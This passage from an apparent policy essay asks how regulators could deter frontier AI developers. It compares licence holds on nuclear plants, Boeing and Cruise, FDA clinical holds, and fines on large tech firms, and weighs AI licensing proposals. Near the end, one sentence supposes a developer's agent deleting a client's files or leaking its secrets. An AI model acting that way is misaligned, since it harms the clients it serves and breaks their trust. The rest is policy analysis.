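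Penalties for concealment would then have to be heavier than those for honest mistakes. Staley's 2018 fine is a poor model for this, since he tried to identify a whistleblower and still ran the bank for another three years.

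## Nuclear, aviation and robotaxi cases of licence conditions and holds

A supervisor that wants to ban an executive has to prove what that person did wrong, and the case can take years. It can act much sooner if the firm needs a licence. An unlicensed firm may do anything the law does not forbid, and an official who wants to stop it usually has to show a breach. A licensed firm may not start until the supervisor agrees, and the supervisor can attach conditions to its agreement. In the United States the burden of proof falls roughly like this:

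| Step | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The firm applies for permission | The firm must show that it meets the standard |
| Conditions | The supervisor adds duties or limits | The supervisor must justify them if the firm objects |
| Amendment | The firm or the supervisor wants to change the terms | Whoever wants the change must justify it |
| Suspension | The supervisor stops the activity for a time | The supervisor needs evidence, and must defend the order if the firm asks for a hearing |
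| Revocation | The supervisor ends the permission | The supervisor must prove its grounds |
| Restart | The firm asks to resume | The firm must show that it has fixed the fault |

An agency must normally warn the firm in writing and give it a chance to comply before suspending or revoking a licence. It may skip the warning if the breach was deliberate or if safety requires fast action. After a suspension, the burden of proof returns to the firm. The supervisor needs enough evidence to stop the activity once, and the firm then loses money for as long as doubts remain.

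### Millstone

In the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, kept all three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut, partly because managers had punished staff who raised safety problems.

Northeast Utilities had already shut down all three reactors at its Millstone plant when the NRC restricted their restart, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper from the agency's senior manager to its commissioners. The company closed one reactor to refuel it in November 1995 and the other two in early 1996 after finding problems with safety equipment. That June, the NRC put Millstone in a category of plants that may not restart without the commissioners' permission. Because the reactors were already off, the NRC never had to prove that running them was dangerous. An AI supervisor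 would have the same advantage before a model's release.

Two orders set the terms for restarting Millstone. The first, in August 1996, required outsiders to check the company's repairs to the plant's design. The second, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), concerned the treatment of staff. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone, a sign that the company's own system for handling concerns did not work. The company's studies had found much the same faults since 1991, and earlier NRC enforcement had not fixed them.

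Before any reactor could restart, the company had to produce a plan for dealing with safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and begin carrying it out. It also had to hire an NRC-approved overseer whose members had not worked on the activities they would check. The overseer had free access to the site and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so managers could not soften its findings first. The oversight would continue until the company had shown "by its performance" that it had corrected the problem to the NRC's satisfaction.

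The company, the overseer and the NRC then had to find ways to measure a culture. They used several kinds of evidence:

- The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed employees in the summer of 1997 and again in February 1998. It compared what it found with 12 attributes of a strong safety culture.
- Employees rated their managers on a scale from 1 to 8. The score rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later. Managers who scored below 4 had to work on improving.
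- NRC staff read 18 case files to see whether the company had investigated concerns fairly and promptly and had kept names confidential.
- The company counted "focus areas", the parts of the site where staff had difficulty raising concerns. The count fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998.

Callan concluded that the number of focus areas might no longer be useful, because the company had stopped listing problems it caught early. The managers' ratings may also be unreliable, because employees had an interest in getting the plant open. Employees who own shares in an AI developer would have a similar reason to give reassuring answers in a survey used to decide when a model could go on sale.

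How the company handled bad news was probably better evidence. In the summer of 1997, with the order in force, managers took action against two contractors in a way that could have made other workers afraid to speak up. The company reversed the decision and set up a board to review proposed disciplinary actions. When another dispute arose during an NRC inspection, the company dealt with it more quickly.

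The NRC commissioners let Millstone 3 restart in June 1998. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, reports that NRC staff then visited about every three weeks to see whether the improvement lasted. The commissioners lifted the order on plant employees' concerns in early 1999, and Millstone 2 restarted that May.

Little Harbor's contract barred it from working for the company for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would not write favourable reports in the hope of future business. But the company wanted to keep it as a consultant, and NRC staff, who had found the firm suitably critical, did not object to dropping the bar. Some local people also wanted the firm to stay. But an overseer that expects such a waiver still has the incentive the bar was meant to remove. ANZ's reviewer, Promontory, had reportedly worked for the bank before it began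 checking the bank's corrective work.

The shutdown cost far more than the fine. In December 1997 the NRC proposed penalties of $2.1 million, its largest ever at the time, and NRC (1997) noted that they might have been higher but for the shutdown. That year the company spent nearly $900 million on operating and maintaining Millstone and on buying electricity to replace what the reactors would have produced, according to Northeast Utilities. Operation and maintenance accounted for $551 million, much of which it would have spent anyway. Replacement power therefore cost about

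$900 million − $551 million ≈ $350 million

or more than 160 times the fine. Connecticut's regulators also stopped the company from charging customers for idle reactors. Homes and businesses still had electricity, while the company lost money in both 1997 and 1998. In Becker's terms, the hold's b was fairly low, at least compared with a hold on a product that nobody else can supply.

The oldest reactor, Millstone 1, never reopened. The company retired it in 1998 for cost reasons, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A hold is reversible only if the product is still worth selling when the hold ends. An AI model could lose most of its commercial value in much less than the two years that Millstone 3 spent offline.

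### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the steel lid of its reactor. GAO (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year for an inspection, but the company asked for more time and the NRC let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced the decision. An AI supervisor would face the same problem when deciding whether to hold a release, because it would know that a delay would cost the developer money but be uncertain about the danger.

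After the discovery, the NRC was clearly going to keep the reactor shut. According to the NRC, the owner, FirstEnergy, agreed not to restart it until the company had replaced the lid and changed the plant's safety culture. The NRC again looked at staff surveys, outside assessments and the company's handling of problems. A survey in November 2003 showed attitudes getting worse in some departments, and the NRC examined the reasons before it allowed a restart in March 2004. It then required yearly outside assessments of four subjects, including safety culture, for five years. The NRC reviewed all 20 assessments and continued its extra inspections through 2009.

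FirstEnergy spent about $605 million on the new lid, other modifications and replacement power, as reported in Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) announced the largest single fine that the agency had ever proposed, more than a year after the restart. Even with the $28 million that the company paid to settle with the Justice Department, the shutdown cost about

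$605 million ÷ ($5.45 million + $28 million) ≈ 18

times as much as the penalties. FirstEnergy would have had to pay for some of the repairs in any case, so this somewhat overstates the bite of the hold itself.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aircraft makers need government approval for each design and for the factory that builds it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which gives those approvals in the United States, has used its power over both kinds against Boeing.

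Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries followed. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March 2019, when it cited new evidence linking the crashes. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA approved new pilot training.

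The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, compared with a criminal fine of about $244 million in a 2021 settlement. Much of the $20 billion was compensation to airlines that could not use their planes. Such compensation shifts some of a hold's losses from customers to the firm, so a supervisor has less reason to back down. An AI law could require developers to compensate business customers for holds caused by the developers' own failings, but it could not easily extend this to everyone who relies on a free chatbot.

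After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, and let them return to service after inspections later that month. It also imposed a growth restriction, limiting Boeing to building 38 of the 737 MAX family a month until the FAA was satisfied with the company's quality control. In October 2025, after inspecting the production lines, it raised the limit to 42.

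Boeing's production stayed below the original ceiling for more than a year because of quality problems and then a strike, so the cap had little effect at first. It did stop Boeing from speeding up before the FAA was ready, which was the main danger. An AI supervisor could similarly set a limit that leaves a troubled developer's present business alone and constrains the developer only when it tries to expand.

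The FAA had also taken away Boeing's authority to certify its own new aircraft as safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking turns to issue the certificates. A supervisor could treat safety testing at an AI developer in the same way. A developer in good standing would run its own tests before a release, and one that had abused that trust would have to wait for the supervisor's staff to run them. This condition would delay the developer's releases without taking anything away from existing users.

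### Cruise's permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives driverless-car companies separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public. On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

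The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October with no fixed end date, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It complained that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting after the accident. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

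Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. It never reopened the driverless service. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. State and federal authorities had by then imposed penalties of

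$112,500 + $1.5 million + $500,000 ≈ $2.1 million

which General Motors would hardly have noticed.

The suspension was probably not the only reason Cruise shut down, since General Motors also cited the cost of the business and growing competition. But it threatened the company far more than the fines did. It was also easy for the DMV to impose, because Cruise had few passengers and they could use ordinary taxis or Waymo, a rival driverless service that kept running. Suspending an AI model that millions of people use at work would be much harder.

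### Clinical holds on drug trials

The authorities stopped all these companies after a crisis, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial as part of its ordinary work. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its plan and safety evidence. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one under way.

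The FDA can put a trial on hold if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, without proving that the drug is dangerous. It can give the order by telephone and send its reasons within 30 days. A partial hold can stop only the highest dose. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to say whether the trial may go ahead. These deadlines protect the company from indefinite delay, though the FDA can still reply that the answer is inadequate.

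In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine after a volunteer in Britain developed neurological symptoms. The British trial resumed within a week, but the FDA kept the American one on hold until 23 October, even though the US government badly wanted a vaccine and had promised the project up to $1.2 billion.

The threat of a clinical hold is credible partly because the product is not yet on sale and the company expects the FDA to ask questions. An AI supervisor could create similar conditions by requiring developers to release powerful models in stages, starting with a small group of users. It could then stop the next stage, or disable one risky function, without withdrawing the service from everyone.

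### What an AI licence would cover

A detailed 2023 proposal for licensing frontier AI would have required a licence to release the most dangerous models widely, and perhaps another to develop them. The proposal said that licensing the models of that time might be too heavy a burden. It also said that thieves could steal a model before its release, so a release licence alone might come too late. The proposal had precedents for controlling development. For example, experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

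*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) divides AI development into three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model, and releasing it. Smith suggests that Microsoft, for example, could need a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Licence terms could include protection against theft, tests during training, and monitoring after release. A government could instead license only the release, and refuse the licence if the developer had trained the model carelessly.

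Separate licences would give a supervisor more choice of sanction. It could block a release without stopping research, or stop the next training run while customers kept using the current model. A single licence covering everything would be simpler, but revoking it would be the kind of drastic sanction that Braithwaite thought a regulator could rarely use.

The campaign group ControlAI also proposes three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they added no significant capability.

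The two thresholds do not fit together very well. A data centre exactly at its threshold would need

10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds

or about three years at full speed to train a model that required a training licence. Since one high-end AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, about a hundred chips would be enough to bring a data centre under the scheme. A supervisor with limited staff would have to license many operators that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

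If developers broke certain prohibitions, ControlAI's regulator could revoke their licences, delete their AI systems and prosecute them. One prohibition is on AI systems improving or developing other AI systems. But leading developers are trying to automate much of their own research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. The regulator might therefore have to start by revoking the licence of nearly every frontier company, and the companies would probably not believe that it would do so.

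### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. A threshold based on training compute can miss important models. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computing power to answer each question. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power a developer used to generate training data. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would have a worse effect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

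Some of the risks come from how a developer runs its business, or from several models used together, rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its employees, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. One model might be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but be unable to act by itself, while another could act but not explain, and the danger would come from using the two together. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like financial services, which can become riskier overnight if a bank's procedures fail, than like drugs, which rarely become riskier after leaving the factory.

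The nuclear cases support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about whom the law should cover. NRC licences apply to individual reactors, but the worst faults at Millstone were in the company's management, so the Millstone order covered all three reactors. An AI supervisor would probably want to license the company, so that it could act on poor management, and to approve individual releases, so that it could stop a dangerous model without closing the business. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse a licence, since their argument is only about whom the law should cover.

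### A certificate that a developer can lose

A milder design would let developers operate without permission but reward those that submit to checks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission authorise private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, gross negligence, or harm from a model that the developer uses itself.

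If a developer breaks the rules, the private body can withdraw its protection. How much this would hurt depends on how much the developer fears the lawsuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that it sees a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $5 billion for misuse by its customers. Losing the protection then costs it

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

on average, which a leading developer could easily bear. Losing the certificate could also damage the developer's reputation. Ball expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to companies, especially in regulated industries, and thinks a certificate may matter far more to them than an ordinary government fine. That seems plausible, though these customers might be slow to give up a model that their staff already used every day.

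The commission can also revoke the authorisation of a negligent private body, and then every developer with that body's certificate loses protection. Ball wants this threat to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. But revocation would punish careful developers along with the careless one, and the more clients a body had, the more companies would lobby to save it. Ball admits the power is blunt and reserves it for serious misconduct.

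### Objections to licences and holds

Licences work only if the supervisor can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, doubts that formal safety tests before release would be effective, because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes fast. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a failed test can still justify a hold, and a licence need not depend on tests alone. With no single test for Millstone's culture, the NRC combined interviews, case files and its own inspections, and discounted the measure that had become unreliable.

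Koonin also argues that AI developers depend less on their supervisors than banks do, so a developer that disliked its supervisor "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Relocating would achieve little if the licence covered sales to the country's customers wherever the developer was based. The FAA, for example, could ban the 737 MAX from American airspace whichever country's airline was flying it. Giving a model away would be a drastic step for a company that earns its money by selling access to it, but it is a more realistic threat from one with another source of income, as Meta has in advertising. Licences in one country would still leave developers abroad free to build dangerous models, and Koonin's argument is hard to answer on that point.

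Koonin sees merit in continuous supervision, with confidential access to internal documents and the power to require safeguards. He mainly objects to making developers wait for approval. The US government currently shares that view, at least in law. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and specified that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

Licensing could also protect existing licence holders from competition. Smith warns that complex or overly broad rules could lock in the dominance of a few firms. A spending threshold of $1 billion would spare small start-ups, but a growing company might stay just below it, as some American banks did when a law became stricter at $250 million of assets. A supervisor could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as spending rises. It could also watch for incumbents asking for expensive rules that do little for safety.

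An official might refuse a licence for a bad reason, such as a grudge against the company or a wish to favour its competitor. The discretion that lets a supervisor act quickly also makes this possible. Published reasons and a right to a hearing, both of which the NRC gave at Millstone, make an arbitrary decision easier to challenge. Under the FDA's rule, a trial may begin if the agency does nothing for 30 days, so officials cannot block a company by staying silent. An AI supervisor would need enough staff to meet such a deadline, or dangerous models would be approved by default. Ball would limit the commission to narrow powers and let developers choose between several private bodies. That protects a developer from one hostile official, but it also lets the developer look for a lenient body.

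### What a hold cannot reach

A supervisor has to decide whether to impose a deployment hold on an open model before the developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that let other people run the model. A hold is of little use after that, because neither ordering the developer to remove its own copies nor using the EU's power to withdraw a model can recover the copies on other people's computers. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

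A ban on release also doesn't stop the developer from using a model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A hold can cover internal use if the order is written to include it, but the supervisor also needs access to the company to check that it is obeying, because a model running in the developer's own data centre may give no outward sign. Compliance was easier to check at Millstone, where anyone could find out whether the plant was supplying electricity.

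## The record of fines against very large firms

A supervisor can fine a developer over a model that the developer has already published or uses only internally, where a deployment hold is of little help. It can also fine a developer that has no licence. Regulators have fined the largest technology companies many times, so there is more evidence about fines than about most of the other sanctions, though much of it is discouraging.

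### Facebook's $5 billion

The FTC's $5 billion fine on Facebook in July 2019 was almost 20 times the largest privacy or data-security penalty that any authority had imposed before, according to the FTC (2019). Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the fine took

$5 billion ÷ $55.8 billion ≈ 9 percent

of a year's sales. That is only about a month's revenue, as KPAX's *Facebook will pay an unprecedented $5 billion penalty over privacy breaches* (2019) pointed out, but it is still a much larger share than most fines on technology companies.

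Investors showed little concern about the US Federal Trade Commission's fine against Facebook. In April 2019 the company told them to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and its shares rose almost 6 percent the next day because the quarter's results were strong. On 12 July, when the press reported that the commission had approved a settlement of about $5 billion, the shares rose nearly 2 percent. That added about $10 billion to Facebook's market value, twice the fine.

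Facebook's share price could rise despite the cost of the fine because share prices respond to surprises, and investors had known the likely amount for months. They were probably relieved that the settlement did not limit how Facebook used personal data to sell advertising. Facebook's revenue grew by 27 percent that year.

The fine also came late. It punished Facebook for breaking a settlement order that the company had accepted in 2012 without a fine. According to the FTC, Facebook removed an important privacy disclosure four months after that order became final. In 2014 it promised to stop giving outside apps data about their users' friends, but the FTC alleges that it did not fully stop until at least June 2018. Facebook therefore benefited from the breach for about six years before it paid anything. Both commissioners who voted against the settlement thought the fine was too small, according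 to ProgramBusiness' *Facebook Agrees to Pay $5 Billion in FTC Settlement*.

### European fines in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission has fined technology companies under three sets of rules. Competition law forbids abuse of a dominant position, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online content and advertising. The table compares each fine with the group's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year.

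| Fine | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Years from opening to decision | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android phones (competition, 2018) | €4.34 billion, later €4.125 billion | 4.5% | 3.3 | Changed its licences and offered users a choice of search engine |
| Google, advertising technology (competition, September 2025) | €2.95 billion | 1% | 4.2 | Offered changes but refused to sell part of the business |
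| Apple, App Store (DMA, April 2025) | €500 million | 0.15% | 1.1 | Changed its terms, though app developers say not enough |
| Meta, use of personal data (DMA, April 2025) | €200 million | 0.14% | 1.1 | Promised users an option with less personalised advertising |
| X, verification and transparency (DSA, December 2025) | €120 million | Not public | 2.0 | Proposed remedies that the Commission accepted |
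| Google, Search and Play (DMA, July 2026) | €890 million | 0.25% | 2.3 | Had begun testing changes before the fine |

The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act* (2025) describes the grounds for Apple's fine, which was about a seventieth of that maximum. A company can estimate the cost of a breach from the fines regulators have imposed instead of the legal maximum. The worked example of a developer tempted to release a model early assumed that the supervisor would impose the largest possible fine, but this record suggests that the actual fine would be much smaller.

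The newer laws seem to be faster to enforce. The European Commission took more than three years to fine Meta €798 million in a competition case it opened in June 2021 (Fortune, 2024). Under the Digital Markets Act, it needed one to two and a half years, partly because it did not have to show that the conduct had harmed competition. An AI law that listed specific duties would probably also be faster to enforce.

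The appeals then take much longer. The EU's highest court upheld Google's Android fine in July 2026, eight years after the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Apple appealed in July 2025, and Meta has also appealed, according to PPC Land. X appealed its €120 million fine in February 2026 (The Record, *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*). The US Justice Department has since backed X's case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

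### Whether conduct changed

Most of the companies changed something, but it is hard to attribute the changes to the fines. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes that Google had already started testing new search results and had introduced new terms for app developers. The Commission gave it 60 days to comply fully or risk further penalties. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) says Google would probably avoid further penalties because of its progress. Google's changes look more like part of a negotiation that included the fine than a reaction to losing €890 million.

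Apple was unusually open about why it changed its terms. *Apple Challenges 'Unprecedented' €500M EU Fine Over App Store Steering Rules* (MacRumors, 2025) quotes its statement that it did so "to avoid punitive daily fines". Apple said this to argue that the Commission had forced the change, but the explanation is plausible, and Apple apparently responded to a penalty it had not yet received.

The changes may also be shallow. A year after the fine, the Coalition for App Fairness complained in its *DMA Health Check* (2026) that Apple let developers link to cheaper offers elsewhere but showed users a discouraging warning first. The coalition represents app developers who want lower fees, so it has an interest in finding fault. Still, an AI developer could comply just as grudgingly, for example by running every required safety test in the way least likely to find a problem.

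X disputed its €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act in court but fixed the faults anyway. The European Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023 (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and it accepted X's remedies in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The size of the fine is unlikely to explain why X made the changes, because €120 million is very little money to Elon Musk. The decision also ordered X to comply, and ignoring the order could have led to larger penalties.

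Meta's record suggests that a fine for one practice does little to change others. Fifteen months after the DMA fine, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accused Meta of failing to assess how features such as infinite scroll affected its users' health. A capital add-on is less limited in this way because it applies to how the whole bank manages risk.

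Google has received €10.38 billion in EU competition fines over almost two decades, according to Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act*. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, so roughly one month's profit would have covered all the fines.

### Two fines that courts struck down

Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, began investigating Amazon's targeted advertising in 2019 and fined the company €746 million in 2021. A court upheld the decision in March 2025, as Paperjam reports, but a higher court annulled the fine a year later. By then the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an authority must consider whether a company was at least negligent before fining it, and the CNPD had not properly considered this.

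Before the hearing, Amazon had complied with the order to change the advertising, according to CNPD (2026). The higher court agreed with nearly all of the CNPD's analysis, but the authority must now reconsider the fine.

Italy's case against OpenAI allows a more direct comparison, because the same authority, the Garante, used both a hold and a fine on the same AI developer. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These changes were fairly easy, and OpenAI may also have feared that other countries would copy the ban.

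In late 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period, but it was small for a company with billions in revenue. A judge suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI supplied a bank guarantee for the full amount.

A year later the court annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under EU data-protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main European office leads any case that crosses borders. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had charged the company (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the judge held that it should have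 sent the case to Ireland.

PPC Land points out that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends its timeline with the annulment and lists no appeal. An AI law could avoid this outcome by settling which authority is responsible on the day a case opens.

Ireland's authority has also got results without fines, by getting companies to delay or stop using people's posts to train AI. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later, once it had satisfied the regulator with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to court over X's use of posts to train its Grok chatbot, and within weeks X agreed to stop for good.

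### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make behaviour worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini counted the parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six centres began to charge 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

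The number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no similar rise at the other four centres.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Alternatively, they may not have known how the centre would punish lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. The experiment cannot show which is right, and either would explain why ending the fine did not help.

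The second explanation applies more easily to companies, because companies do not feel guilt. A developer that has never faced an AI supervisor might fear severe punishment for skipping a safety test. If the supervisor's first fine is trivial, every other developer learns that the fear was exaggerated. But the first explanation may matter too, because many people who work at AI developers care about safety. A fixed penalty could make it easier for a manager to tell them that a delay costs $50 million a week while the fine is only $10 million.

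This was one experiment with a very small fine, so it does not show that large fines fail. A fine of 1,000 shekels would surely have made most parents arrive on time.

### Why bad publicity may not help

A company that breaks the law may also lose customers, or have to pay more to borrow. If these losses are large, even a small fine can accompany a severe punishment. Jonathan Karpoff and various co-authors have measured them through share prices. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of misconduct comes out and subtract the parts that have another explanation:

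loss of reputation = fall in market value − legal penalties − correction of false accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that authorities had pursued for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2002 in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008). Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar a company had added to its value by misleading investors, it lost on average that dollar, another 36 cents in expected penalties, and $2.71 in reputation.

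Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had found a very different result in a 2005 study of 478 environmental violations by listed companies from 1980 to 2000. The companies' market values fell by about as much as they had to pay in penalties and clean-up costs, so almost none of the fall reflected lost reputation.

The likely reason is that investors and customers punish a company when they expect it to cheat them next. People who live beside a polluted river usually do no business with the company, so they have none to withdraw. A later British study by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo supports this explanation. It found that financial firms lost nearly nine times the fine when they had wronged customers or investors, and nothing measurable when the victims were outsiders.

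The worst AI safety failures would probably resemble pollution, in that most of the harm would fall on people who are not the firm's customers. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are the hospital and its patients, while the developer's subscribers still have a product that works. Some subscribers may prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses less often. In March 2018, news outlets reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook's shares fell about 7 percent on the next trading day but recovered within two months. Its paying customers were advertisers, who did not share the users' reason to be angry.

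Other AI failures do hurt customers. A developer will lose business if its agent deletes a client's files or leaks the client's secrets, and banks or hospitals may avoid a supplier that seems careless in general. Developers therefore already have a commercial reason to prevent these failures. When the risk is to outsiders, the supervisor cannot count on lost business to make the total penalty much larger than a small fine.

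### The AI Act's maximum beside the developers' money

The AI Act's 3 percent cap applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The cap for a fine in 2026 would depend on 2025 revenue, which press reports put at about $4.5 billion for Anthropic and $13 billion for OpenAI. Alphabet reported $403 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.5 billion | $13 billion | $403 billion |
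| Maximum fine (3%) | $135 million | $390 million | $12.1 billion |
| Market value | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) | $4 trillion (January 2026) |
| Fine as a share of market value | 0.008% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The maximum fine would take

$135 million ÷ $81 billion ≈ 0.17 percent

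of that. If the company kept the money in safe assets paying 4 percent a year, the interest would cover the fine in about 15 days. Even with ten times the revenue, the maximum would be $1.35 billion, or less than 2 percent of the cash raised.

For Alphabet, the maximum fine is about 9 percent of a year's profit, assuming the Commission counts the whole group's revenue. That would hurt, but it is roughly equal to all of Google's EU competition fines combined, which did not stop the company from growing.

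Anthropic's maximum fine is so low because the cap depends on last year's sales, while investors pay for the profits they expect. If a developer's revenue grows several times over each year, the cap is always based on sales much lower than its current ones. In the example of the untested model that earned $20 million a day, Anthropic could pay the maximum fine from the model's first week of sales.

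### Designs with more bite

A daily penalty grows until the company complies, so delay no longer pays. The DMA allows up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover. For Apple, with revenue of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year, that is

0.05 × $391 billion ÷ 366 ≈ $53 million a day

and would have exceeded the original €500 million fine within 11 days. This makes Apple's explanation for changing its terms easy to believe. A daily penalty is also the kind of fine most like a capital add-on, because it lasts until the company has fixed the fault.

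However, the daily penalty has to exceed what the breach earns. A developer with revenue of $60 billion takes in about $164 million a day, so the DMA's rate would cost it $8 million a day. If an untested model earns $20 million a day, the developer can pay the penalty indefinitely and keep $12 million a day. The supervisor would need a rate above 12 percent of daily revenue, or a deployment hold.

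Disgorgement makes a company hand over what it gained from the breach. This is not enough on its own by Becker's condition, because if the chance of punishment is one half, the company has to pay more than twice the gain. The gain is also hard to measure when a developer's early release wins customers who stay for years. American courts generally limit disgorgement to net profits, and a developer that spends all its revenue on computing power may not have any.

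The FTC has partly avoided the limits of fines by ordering companies to delete the product at issue. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, destroy facial-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model could cost a developer billions. Deletion makes sense if the developer trained the model unlawfully, but seems excessive if the model only needs more testing.

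Tying the maximum fine to training costs, as in the UK proposal, works better for a young company than for an established one. A $1 billion training run would give Anthropic a ceiling more than seven times its ceiling under the AI Act. Alphabet's ceiling would fall from $12.1 billion to the cost of its largest run. A law could use the higher of the two figures.

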